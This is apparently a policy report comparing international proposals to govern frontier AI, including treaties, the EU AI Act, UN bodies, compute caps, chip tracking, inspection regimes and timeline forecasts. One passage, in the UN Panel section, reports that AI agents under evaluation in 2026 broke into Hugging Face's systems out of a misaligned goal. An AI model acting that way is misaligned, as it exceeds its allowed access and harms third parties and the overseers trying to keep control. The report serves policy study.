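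Even if the United States ratified the convention, the exemptions would leave out most of the work that the safety plans want to control. The convention does not cover research on AI that is not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an American company began to train a far more capable model, the training run would therefore probably fall outside the convention, although a test in which the model broke into a hospital's computers might be covered. The government would not have to apply the convention to a model that an intelligence agency trained to protect national security, and national defence is outside its scope altogether.

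The convention also gives governments some choice about how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, so it is not a natural basis for controlling chip sales.

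Article 16 comes closest to providing for a halt. It requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. The article doesn't cover training runs, and each government decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights or democracy.

The convention's only international body is a Conference of the Parties, in which governments exchange information, recommend how to interpret the text and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must send the conference a report within two years of joining and set up independent oversight at home. The conference has no inspectors, and it cannot fine a company or overrule a government. It can restrict the participation of a state whose Council of Europe membership has ended because it seriously violated the organisation's principles, but this is a weak penalty because it only limits the state's role in discussions.

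States could build on this convention, since its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. A protocol on dangerous AI would fit the method that Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend. But it would be a poor route for any plan that needs China. Because China did not help draft the convention, it could join only by invitation, after the convention had entered into force and every party had consented. Amending the convention itself would also require every party's acceptance, a serious disadvantage for rules that must keep up with a fast-moving technology.

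### The UN's scientists and its dialogue

The UN includes China and almost every other state. On 26 August 2025, its General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September 2024, governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create both, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). A General Assembly resolution can set up UN bodies, but it cannot require governments to regulate AI companies.

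The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. Its main task is to produce assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. Unlike the scientific commission that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose, the Panel has no role in deciding who may build a model, and governments don't have to act on its findings.

The Panel has still been useful. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By 21 September the Panel had published a brief on the incident. The brief found that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system, according to the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief did not predict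 a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think that people would keep control. It suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the UN Security Council's responsibility.

Forty experts from all regions reached a common view within a few months, which weakens the objection that an international scientific body would always be too slow to follow AI. But they were studying an incident that was already public. The Panel's task of synthesising research would not entitle it to find out what a company is training now.

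The Dialogue is an annual meeting at which governments and others discuss international cooperation. The UN formally launched it on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* (2025). The July 2025 draft of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. Under that wording, neither could take up a secret military project to build superintelligence, which is one of the main cases that MIRI's draft agreement is designed to cover.

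*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) proposes making these two bodies part of a binding system. States would use the Dialogue to negotiate a narrow treaty on loss of control and on the use of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The treaty would cover models that were trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and were well beyond the previous state of the art. The Panel would review the threshold regularly. National governments would keep control of all other AI policy. Stauffacher bases the proposal on banking regulation after 2008, when governments agreed on extra rules only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

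Stauffacher's treaty would require less of most countries than a general AI treaty, and he would offer them help with computing power and open models in return. He notes that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI. These countries are often concerned with getting access to advanced AI rather than stopping it.

Based on McCandlish's figure, though, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would be exempt if a model had to meet both conditions. Giving the Panel control of the threshold would also give governments a much stronger reason to fight over its 40 seats, because its estimates would decide which companies faced restrictions.

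### From Bletchley to the Paris declaration

The summit declarations are easier to adopt because they are not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks and to meet again, but did not create a body or set any limits.

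At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. But each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has reached them, and a company that broke its promise would be criticized but not penalized.

Later summits did not turn these promises into law. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, although China signed it. The summit in New Delhi a year later ended with another non-binding declaration.

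The most specific text so far came from a smaller meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Governments, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of their non-sensitive findings. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

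The developers promised to have mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use", two stages that the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out. But the declaration sets no level of risk at which a developer must stop a training run, and it gives no outsider the power to order a stop. If the British institute told OpenAI that a run had become too dangerous, OpenAI could continue the run and still comply with the declaration, as long as it had a working off-switch.

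Its other commitments leave similar discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate", consistent with their existing arrangements. On serious incidents, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in countries that have no such standards.

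The text and the list of supporters changed after the meeting. An earlier version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists six states and ten companies. Its urgent priorities are transparency, incident reporting and risk management, to which the Dutch government's version adds "verification". None of the commitments specifies who would verify what, so the addition does not create an inspectorate, though it may help governments that want to raise verification next time.

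Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That is a fair description of its legal force, but common evaluation methods would help any later treaty. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, for example, could hardly work if each country's institute tested models differently.

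### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and China suggested basing it there. China presented the organization as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to coordinate rules and technical standards. The proposal did not include a right to enter data centres, a limit on training or penalties for members.

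This could appeal to many of the 118 countries that Stauffacher describes. It also shows that China is willing to host an international body, which matters for any plan that needs its participation. But an organisation for spreading AI would need a very different mandate to restrain anyone. It also might not suit the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published days before Li's speech, included countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

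### The EU AI Act, the nearest existing case

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces it for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, so a company deals with one regulator for these models instead of 27. National governments have in effect given part of their authority over these models to an international body, as the safety plans would ask the United States and China to do.

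The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times that much. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model just as capable.

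When a model exceeds the Act's compute threshold, its developer has extra duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer needs no licence, and exceeding the threshold does not make the model illegal. The threshold is ten times the compute at which MAGIC or MIRI's draft would ban a training run.

If the AI Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents and information from the developer. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a remote interface or to the source code. A scientific panel can also prompt an evaluation by alerting the Office to a risk, whereas no regulator has to respond to a warning from the UN's Panel. The Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

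A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can use these powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026.

All of this depends on a company offering its model in the EU. The Act then covers American and Chinese companies too, even if they trained the model elsewhere. But it does not apply to research and development before a model goes on the market, and it exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American company trained a model far beyond Grok 4 and used it only for its own research in California, the AI Office could not test the model or stop it. Yet many of the safety plans treat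 a model that speeds up AI research inside a company as the most dangerous kind.

The Commission's main threat is the loss of sales in the EU. This is a strong deterrent for a company whose investors expect it to sell chatbots to the EU's 450 million people, but not for one that expects superintelligence to be worth more than every existing market. A government with its own military project would have even less reason to care about losing those sales.

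The EU AI Act is better evidence that states can share authority over AI companies than over AI's most dangerous uses. EU members already had a common market, a common court and decades of practice in obeying the Commission, yet they still kept control of national security. The United States and China would start without any of those shared institutions, and each would most want to protect its control over national security.

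### What leaders promised in autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

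They also called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed capability thresholds. This is the closest that so many governments have come to endorsing an international authority, but the institution they described would be weak compared with those in the safety plans. MIRI's draft, for example, would allow inspectors to stop training before it begins.

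The call does not bind its signatories even to begin exploring, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, while Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that they wanted international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Guterres's November request is not binding either.

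Trump has been more willing to discuss AI directly with China. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel resembles the secure lines between senior officials in MIRI's list of gradual steps. It could keep an accident from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, for example if an AI agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, but it does not limit what either country may build.

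Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released afterwards contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's November report on the talks.

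Because the United States and China have no agreed text, either government can later decide what it agreed to. "Human control" could mean a ban on AI that nobody can switch off, or only a requirement that an officer approve each missile strike. Only the ban would affect a company training a superintelligence. Still, nearly every plan needs the consent of both countries, so their vague conversation may matter more than a precise declaration that neither has signed.

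### The legal steps still missing

Before inspectors could enter private data centres, states would have to ratify a treaty giving named inspectors a right of entry, and each state would need a law opening the data centres to them. The Chemical Weapons Convention required both steps in the United States. Two-thirds of the senators voting had to consent to the treaty, and a 1998 law then set out how officials could get a warrant if a company refused to let inspectors in. An AI treaty would need the same Senate majority unless the president used a weaker form of agreement.

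A cap on compute would need a number in a treaty, a rule for changing it, and national laws that punish anyone who exceeds it. The EU already has part of this. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. But the European Parliament and the member governments would have to amend the Act to turn the threshold into a ban.

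An international body could stop a training run only if it had the authority to bind its members and national law made companies obey its decisions. Within the EU, legislators would have to remove the exemption for research on AI that is not yet on the market. That would still leave out military laboratories, because the EU's founding treaties reserve national security for the member states, and all 27 would have to agree to change those treaties.

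A government can take chips from a company under national law, but this could be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. At about $31,000 per H100, the 2025 price in MIRI's example, compensation for 100,000 chips would be about $3 billion. A treaty could avoid much of this cost by leaving the chips with their owners and controlling their use, as MIRI's draft mostly does.

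Taking chips from a state that refuses to give them up would require force. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it overrides any conflicting treaty. Members of MIRI's coalition might consent in advance to Protective Actions against themselves, though lawyers would dispute how far such consent could go. A country that never joined would not have consented. The Security Council could authorise an attack on its data centres, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto that.

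Economic sanctions are the easiest of these powers to obtain. The Security Council can order every UN member to impose them, subject to the same vetoes. States could also promise in an AI treaty to restrict trade with offenders. Any government can restrict its own exports without a treaty, as the United States does with chips for China. But no body has the authority to decide that a state has broken an AI agreement, and no states have promised to act on such a decision.

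| Power | Council of Europe convention (not in force by October 2026) | UN Panel and Dialogue | Summit and Paris declarations | US–China talks | EU AI Act | Legal step still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | No; parties report on themselves | No | Voluntary outside testing | No | Can demand information and test models offered in the EU | Treaty right of entry, plus national laws opening data centres |
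| Cap compute | No | No | No | No | No; extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Treaty limit and national bans; for the EU, an amended Act |
| Stop a run | No | No | Developers keep off-switches and decide when to use them | No | No; can withdraw a model from the EU market | Binding decisions by an international body, which national law enforces |
| Seize chips | No | No | No | No | No | National law with compensation; against an unwilling state, Security Council authorisation |
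| Sanction | No | No | No | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Treaty duty to penalise offenders, or a Security Council decision |

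## Powers and enforcement compared

Eight of the plans would give an international body the powers in the table below. *A Narrow Path* proposes the commission, and Aguirre's plan proposes the chip agency.

| Body | Job | Compute limit | Power over chips | Power over research | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Build advanced AI alone | 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone else | Members list chips and control exports | Vets its own results before sharing them | Cloud companies; members check one another | Not stated | Member states |
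| Joint AGI project (Forethought) | Build AGI first | 10²⁷ FLOP without its approval | Members refuse AI trade with offenders | Sole right to large runs aimed at automating AI research | Its testers and supervisors inside companies | Two-thirds of votes | Member states |
| International AI Safety Commission | Check national bans | National licence thresholds; a cap on each data centre | Monitors stocks | Members ban AI that improves AI | Commission and members | Member states | Member states |
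| US–China coalition (MIRI) | Enforce a halt | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for retraining existing models | Registers chips, approves transfers, can limit production | Bans or monitors work on better training methods and chips | Inspectors; US and Chinese intelligence | The US and China jointly; any member alone on using force | Member states |
| Chip agency | Keep the compute caps | 10²⁷ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s in use | Receives reports from chips; sellers issue licences | None | The chips themselves | Not stated | Governments and chip sellers |
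| IOCCR | Hold most frontier chips | A threshold that falls over time | Physical custody | No large-scale AI research outside its sites | IOCCR and members | IOCCR, or about 30% of members | IOCCR or states |
| Network of safety institutes (Conditional AI Safety Treaty) | Test large models | Institutes choose it | Sellers and cloud companies report | None | Institutes and cloud companies | Institutes | Member states |
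| Framework convention's council and agency | Sort AI by risk | None; four risk tiers | Not part of the tiers | Riskiest permitted work only in a joint laboratory | Agency | Council | Member states |

### Where each limit puts the danger

The loosest fixed limit, Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, is 1,000 times the strictest, MIRI's 10²⁴, though Aguirre counts more kinds of computing toward his cap, which narrows the gap somewhat. The limits differ mainly because Aguirre and MIRI disagree about which models are dangerous. The dates of the plans explain little of the difference, since both limits were proposed in the same year.

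Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a compute limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, leaving a margin for better ones. Hausenloy and colleagues chose the same limit based on how much compute frontier models were using in 2023.

Aguirre chose a cap above anything that developers had trained by early 2025, and he would raise or lower it as researchers learned how ability grows with compute. He assumes that models already on sale are tolerable and that a runaway superintelligence would need much more compute than they did. His cap can be looser because he relies on liability and national regulators to deal with AGI. Forethought's limit is even looser in one respect, because a company could exceed it with the joint project's approval.

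Much of the present frontier lies between the limits of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Both models would be illegal to train under MAGIC or MIRI's draft but fall below the limit in the other two plans. The choice of limit therefore depends largely on whether models like these, or improved versions of them, are already too dangerous to build.

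### What better algorithms do to a limit

A limit in FLOP fixes how much computing a developer may use, but the ability that this computing buys keeps rising. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which the compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would do what

3³ × 10²⁴ = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

does today. That is nearly three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. After 6.3 years, a run of 10²⁴ would do what 10²⁷ does today, so the entire gap between the strict and loose limits is worth about six years of progress.

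The latest evidence suggests a rate at least as high. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. According to McCandlish, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under a fifth of Grok 4's total. Even if the first of these models came out as late as December 2026, the compute needed to match Grok 4 would have fallen more than threefold a year. This is a rough comparison between two companies, and xAI may have used its chips less efficiently.

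Supporters of the IOCCR also count improvements that developers make after the main training run, which they estimate add roughly another threefold gain each year. The combined gain would be ninefold a year. Three years from now, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match what a run of 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP achieves today, which is more than Grok 4 used and close to Aguirre's cap.

These rates come from years when companies spent heavily on experiments. A halt would leave researchers with less computing power for testing ideas, so progress would probably be slower, though it might not stop. Scher and colleagues point out that AI systems need far more data to learn than people do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

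An authority can respond by lowering its limit. To keep a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP equally strict at the threefold rate, it would have to lower it to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. A training run of that size would cost about $37,000, based on MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. The authority would also have to lower the size at which owners must register a cluster. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would fall to 0.6 of an H100, so inspectors would be looking for single computers.

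MAGIC, the joint project, the chip agency, the IOCCR and the safety institutes could all lower their limits. They would have to keep doing so, because none of them would stop people from looking for better algorithms in small experiments. Someone would also have to notice each advance in time, but companies have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Keep the Future Human would also allow the chip agency to raise its cap, for example if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

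MIRI's draft restricts research and allows compute limits to be lowered. Its technical body could also test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If new models became more capable without using more compute, the body would know that algorithms were still improving despite the ban. *A Narrow Path* restricts only one source of better algorithms, AI that improves AI, so human researchers could still develop them. However, its test comparing AI with remote workers might catch a small but capable model.

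Because the framework convention's tiers depend on estimated risk, it neither restricts research in general nor sets a compute limit that its members would have to negotiate down every year. But scientists would have to notice when a new method that needs little compute had moved a whole class of models into a higher tier, and counting chips wouldn't reveal this.

Restricting research is the only one of these responses that deals with the cause, but it is also the hardest to verify. Lowering the limit is easier to verify at first and becomes harder with every cut. Lowering it may be enough if the goal is only to gain a few years to prepare, but a halt that has to last for decades almost certainly needs the restrictions on research.

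### Computing at the time of use

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on a problem or by running many copies together. MIRI's training limits count only computing that changes a model's weights, so a week of reasoning would not count toward them. Under the draft, the technical body would watch for new ways to get better results from old models, such as new prompting methods. It could also restrict how fast chips run or exchange data, but the stated purpose is to prevent hidden training, and the draft sets no limit on ordinary use.

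Aguirre limits the total computation that goes into an AI's output to 10²⁷ FLOP, including both training and the work on the answer itself. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, at most 10²⁶ FLOP would remain for any one answer. Using all of it at his speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

The speed cap is still generous, since a system running at that speed would perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, more than eight times what MAGIC would allow for an entire training run. But a lower cap would restrict more of the companies that serve many customers from one large cluster.

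### A hidden site outside the agreement

Suppose a state outside the agreement has hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents at an industrial site, and a member suspects the state of training a model above the limit. The chips would draw about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site of this size.

How long members have to react depends on the limit. By MIRI's calculation, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days. At that rate, it would take 3.2 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the strict plans, the run could be over before the member had finished consulting its allies. Under the loose plans, members would have years to respond, but the state could legally use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model in less than four months. Anthropic used less compute than that for some of the models that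 advanced the frontier in 2026.

In the next table, "silent" means that the plan's text has no rule for that step. "By consent" means that a state outside the treaty would have to agree to let inspectors in, because the treaty does not bind it.

| Body | Who finds the site | Who must agree to act | When inspectors may enter | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Silent on outside states | Silent | Silent | Export controls on chips, designs and equipment |
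| Joint AGI project | Probably the founders' intelligence services | Two-thirds of votes, which requires the US | By consent | Exclusion from AI-related trade |
| International AI Safety Commission | Commission and members | Member states | By consent | Export controls, sanctions, shared intelligence |
| US–China coalition | Members' intelligence services | Nobody; one member may act alone | By consent; the 24-hour deadline can bind only members | Sanctions, then cyberattack, seizure or bombing |
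| Chip agency | Silent if the chips do not report | Silent | Silent | Export controls |
| IOCCR | IOCCR's chip tracking and states | Nobody; one state may act alone | By consent | Trade restrictions, sabotage, then missiles |
| Network of safety institutes | Remote monitoring, customs and financial data | Silent | Foresees inspections; silent on notice | Silent |
| Framework convention's council and agency | Probably the agency | Council; silent on voting | By consent | A penalty, if the council agrees on one |

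Finding the site would not show whether the state was training a model there or only running a chatbot. MIRI's draft partly avoids this problem by reserving potentially dangerous AI chips for members, so the coalition could object to the site itself. A member would still need credible evidence of work toward superintelligence before using force. The draft encourages members to help search for such sites in countries outside the coalition but does not require it.

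Inspectors could resolve the doubt if the state let them in. MIRI's 24-hour deadline is the only one in these texts short enough to matter, but a member would first have five days to explain itself. If the council waited for the explanation before ordering an inspection, a site with 10,000 chips could finish five forbidden runs before the inspectors arrived.

Most of the plans would respond to a refusal by cutting off trade in chips, which would leave the state with the 10,000 chips it already had. Export controls would eventually weaken the site, because AI chips usually last only a few years, but the site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Export controls would be better at enforcing the loose limits, because a run that takes 3.2 years might outlast some of the chips. MIRI's coalition could also stop the state from renting computing power in member countries to add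 to what it had at home.

Chips with built-in licences could stop an unauthorised AI training run without an invasion or an air strike. The chips would need regular licence renewals, and each request could reveal the data centre's location. In the method Aguirre describes, a station sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the station. The seller could also give each chip a fixed list of other chips it may connect to, so a smuggler could not join thousands of them into one cluster. But a state planning a secret project would look for older chips without these controls, or make its own.

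Only MIRI's coalition and the IOCCR's members plan for the use of force. In an emergency, a coalition member could attack without first trying sanctions or other measures. Because the suspected run would take 1.2 days, a government could call almost any such case an emergency, which would remove the draft's main restraint on bombing.

Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments would deny that training a model is an armed attack. Readers who expect a single superintelligence to kill everyone may accept the risk of a mistaken strike. Others will object that the rule lets one government start a war because it fears what is inside a building.

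The outside state could end the attack by giving up or destroying the chips, or by letting the coalition confirm that the work had stopped. A state that had been running only a chatbot would have a strong reason to allow inspection early, but a state with a military secret on the same site might refuse even if it had never trained a model there.

### Who can stop a run

Only the bodies that would control the chips could stop a training run themselves. The IOCCR could cut off any project at its own sites, and MAGIC and the joint project could halt their own training. In Aguirre's plan, chip sellers would have this power by default, while the international agency would only receive the data and help set the limits. He notes that states could enforce the rules themselves, as they do under many treaties.

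MIRI's technical body would have somewhat more power than that agency. It could order a pause in a declared run, and American or Chinese inspectors at the site could refuse to let a run begin. The host government would still have to make the company obey. However, the draft lists remote deactivation as a possible verification method, which would let the Executive Council disable chips when it could not verify how their owner was using them. If engineers could make this secure, the council could stop a run in any declared data centre without the host's help.

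The commission, the safety institutes and the framework convention's agency would have to ask states to act, but their findings could still matter. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that inspections by an international institution could reduce suspicion between states and make conflict less likely. A government might admit an inspector from a neutral body even if it would never admit one from a rival, and other governments would have more reason to believe the neutral inspector's findings.

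Controlling declared chips would not help any of these bodies deal with the hidden site, unless the site's chips needed licences. Member states would have to deal with the site under every plan, and MAGIC, the chip agency and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty give the least detail on how they would do so. MAGIC has the most to lose, because its researchers would be working slowly on safe designs while the hidden site could use the fastest method available.

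## Timelines compared: starting, lasting and ending

These powers help only if an authority has them before a developer builds the AI that the authority's founders fear. The powers also have to last until people can make such AI safe, and someone has to be able to tell when that has happened.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to take effect before anyone trains AI that can do much of AI research on its own. Governments therefore have to compare when that AI will arrive with when a treaty could be in place, and both dates are uncertain.

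### Forecasts from 2027 to 2038

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects such AI very soon. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, unless somebody deliberately slowed development, a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

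Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a pace by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive of their forecasts.

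METR would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, so the forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company. However, the group tried several other methods, some with different data, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts have moved a great deal within a year and could move back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

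Others expect a little more time, or much more. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought in June that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that can take over the world and at least double the pace of science, is 2038, according to Wiblin. He says even an extraordinarily intelligent system in a data centre might lack some abilities it would need to transform the economy immediately. But he cannot rule out transformative AI within nine months, and he does not think uncertainty entitles governments to plan for whichever date suits them. He wants them to prepare for an early arrival while also starting on treaties that may take many years.

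### How long treaties have taken

The next table shows the time from the first prominent formal proposal to entry into force. The last column applies the same pace to Guterres's request of November 2026.

| Agreement | Proposal | In force | Time taken | Same pace from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | American plan, November 1921 | August 1923 | 1 year 9 months | 2028 |
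| IAEA Statute | President Eisenhower's UN speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months | 2030 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal at the UN, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years 5 months | 2038 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft, April 1984 | April 1997 | 13 years | 2039 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Diplomats already had a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, and counting from then would make that convention slower still. But none of the four took effect within a year of its proposal, the time Guterres gave states to finish a framework. Even the pace of the naval treaty would be too slow if the AI Futures Project is right. If Ord's median is right, a treaty as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would arrive in about the same year as the AI.

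The naval treaty had only five members, which favours plans that start with a few states, but a small membership does not guarantee speed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on nuclear weapons in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier treaty draft that accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. START then took three more years to enter into force.

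An agency also needs time to begin work after its treaty takes effect. The IAEA made its first inspections in the early 1960s, several years after its founding. Scher and colleagues would shorten this delay by having states prepare before they sign. Governments would track clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, train staff and set up secure buildings for the chips they had to move. AI companies could install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit the flow of data, so that on the first day inspectors would only have to check them.

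### What has to come first

MIRI based its limits on a start by about November 2027. *A Narrow Path* begins with national laws, which one government can pass without waiting for the others. In October 2024, Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that superintelligence might be three to 15 years away, or between 2027 and 2039. He thought governments would find even a five-to-ten-year deadline hard to meet, and that three years would mean "real trouble".

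Aguirre's plan can begin with a request to companies, but its full version needs new chips. Ansari cites estimates that these chips would not be widespread until 2032 to 2034, even if chip companies started now.

Only a company or a national government could plausibly act by 2027, so Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause, or at least slow substantially, and an international agreement to follow. A pause could give negotiators the time they lack, but it would have to last throughout the talks. Until the agreement took effect, companies would be relying on one another's promises, and each would gain by restarting first.

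### Steps that help even if the next never comes

The gradual route in MIRI's draft has six stages, and Scher and colleagues call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The stage-one promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI would build on a 2024 agreement between the United States and China to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons. If no later stage followed, a surprise attack would be somewhat less likely and each government would know more about the chips on its territory, but no company would have to slow down.

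The secure lines, advance notices and yearly confidential reports of stage two would make each side less likely to mistake a sudden advance for preparation for war, even without a later agreement. The reports would leave out the models' weights and algorithms but include data centre locations, so they would also give each side a list of sites to sabotage if relations broke down.

If the negotiations in stage three failed, the two governments would still have a set of tested methods for checking how chips are used, which they could adopt quickly after an accident. Having these methods ready might save more time than anything else in the first three stages, because designing and testing them can take years even when governments agree.

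AI development would slow only in stage four, when the agreement took effect. States would spend stage five on alignment research and on problems such as unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They would then build superintelligence safely in stage six. If stage six never came, the halt would continue and people would keep the AI they already had.

A gradual route is easier to begin, but it uses up the safety margin in MIRI's limits. Suppose each of the first three stages took two years, so that the halt began at the end of 2032. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one of

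3⁶ × 10²⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

today, which is more than xAI used for Grok 4. The United States and China would have to set a far lower limit than the draft's, or accept that the halt had started after the danger it was supposed to prevent.

### Twenty years, decades or no term

The 20-year aim of *A Narrow Path* gives people a figure to test each measure against. It also reflects Miotti's view that governments need a long time to build institutions and the foundations of a new science. He thought they could do this in less than 20 years if all went well, but he wanted to allow for delays. He also agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, nobody should build superintelligence until people have solved the problems, however long that takes.

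The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but they want an agreement that can last for decades if necessary, because experts disagree about how hard alignment is. Leaders could decide later that a shorter halt was enough. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, Scher and colleagues think governments would want at least several years to deal with the other dangers.

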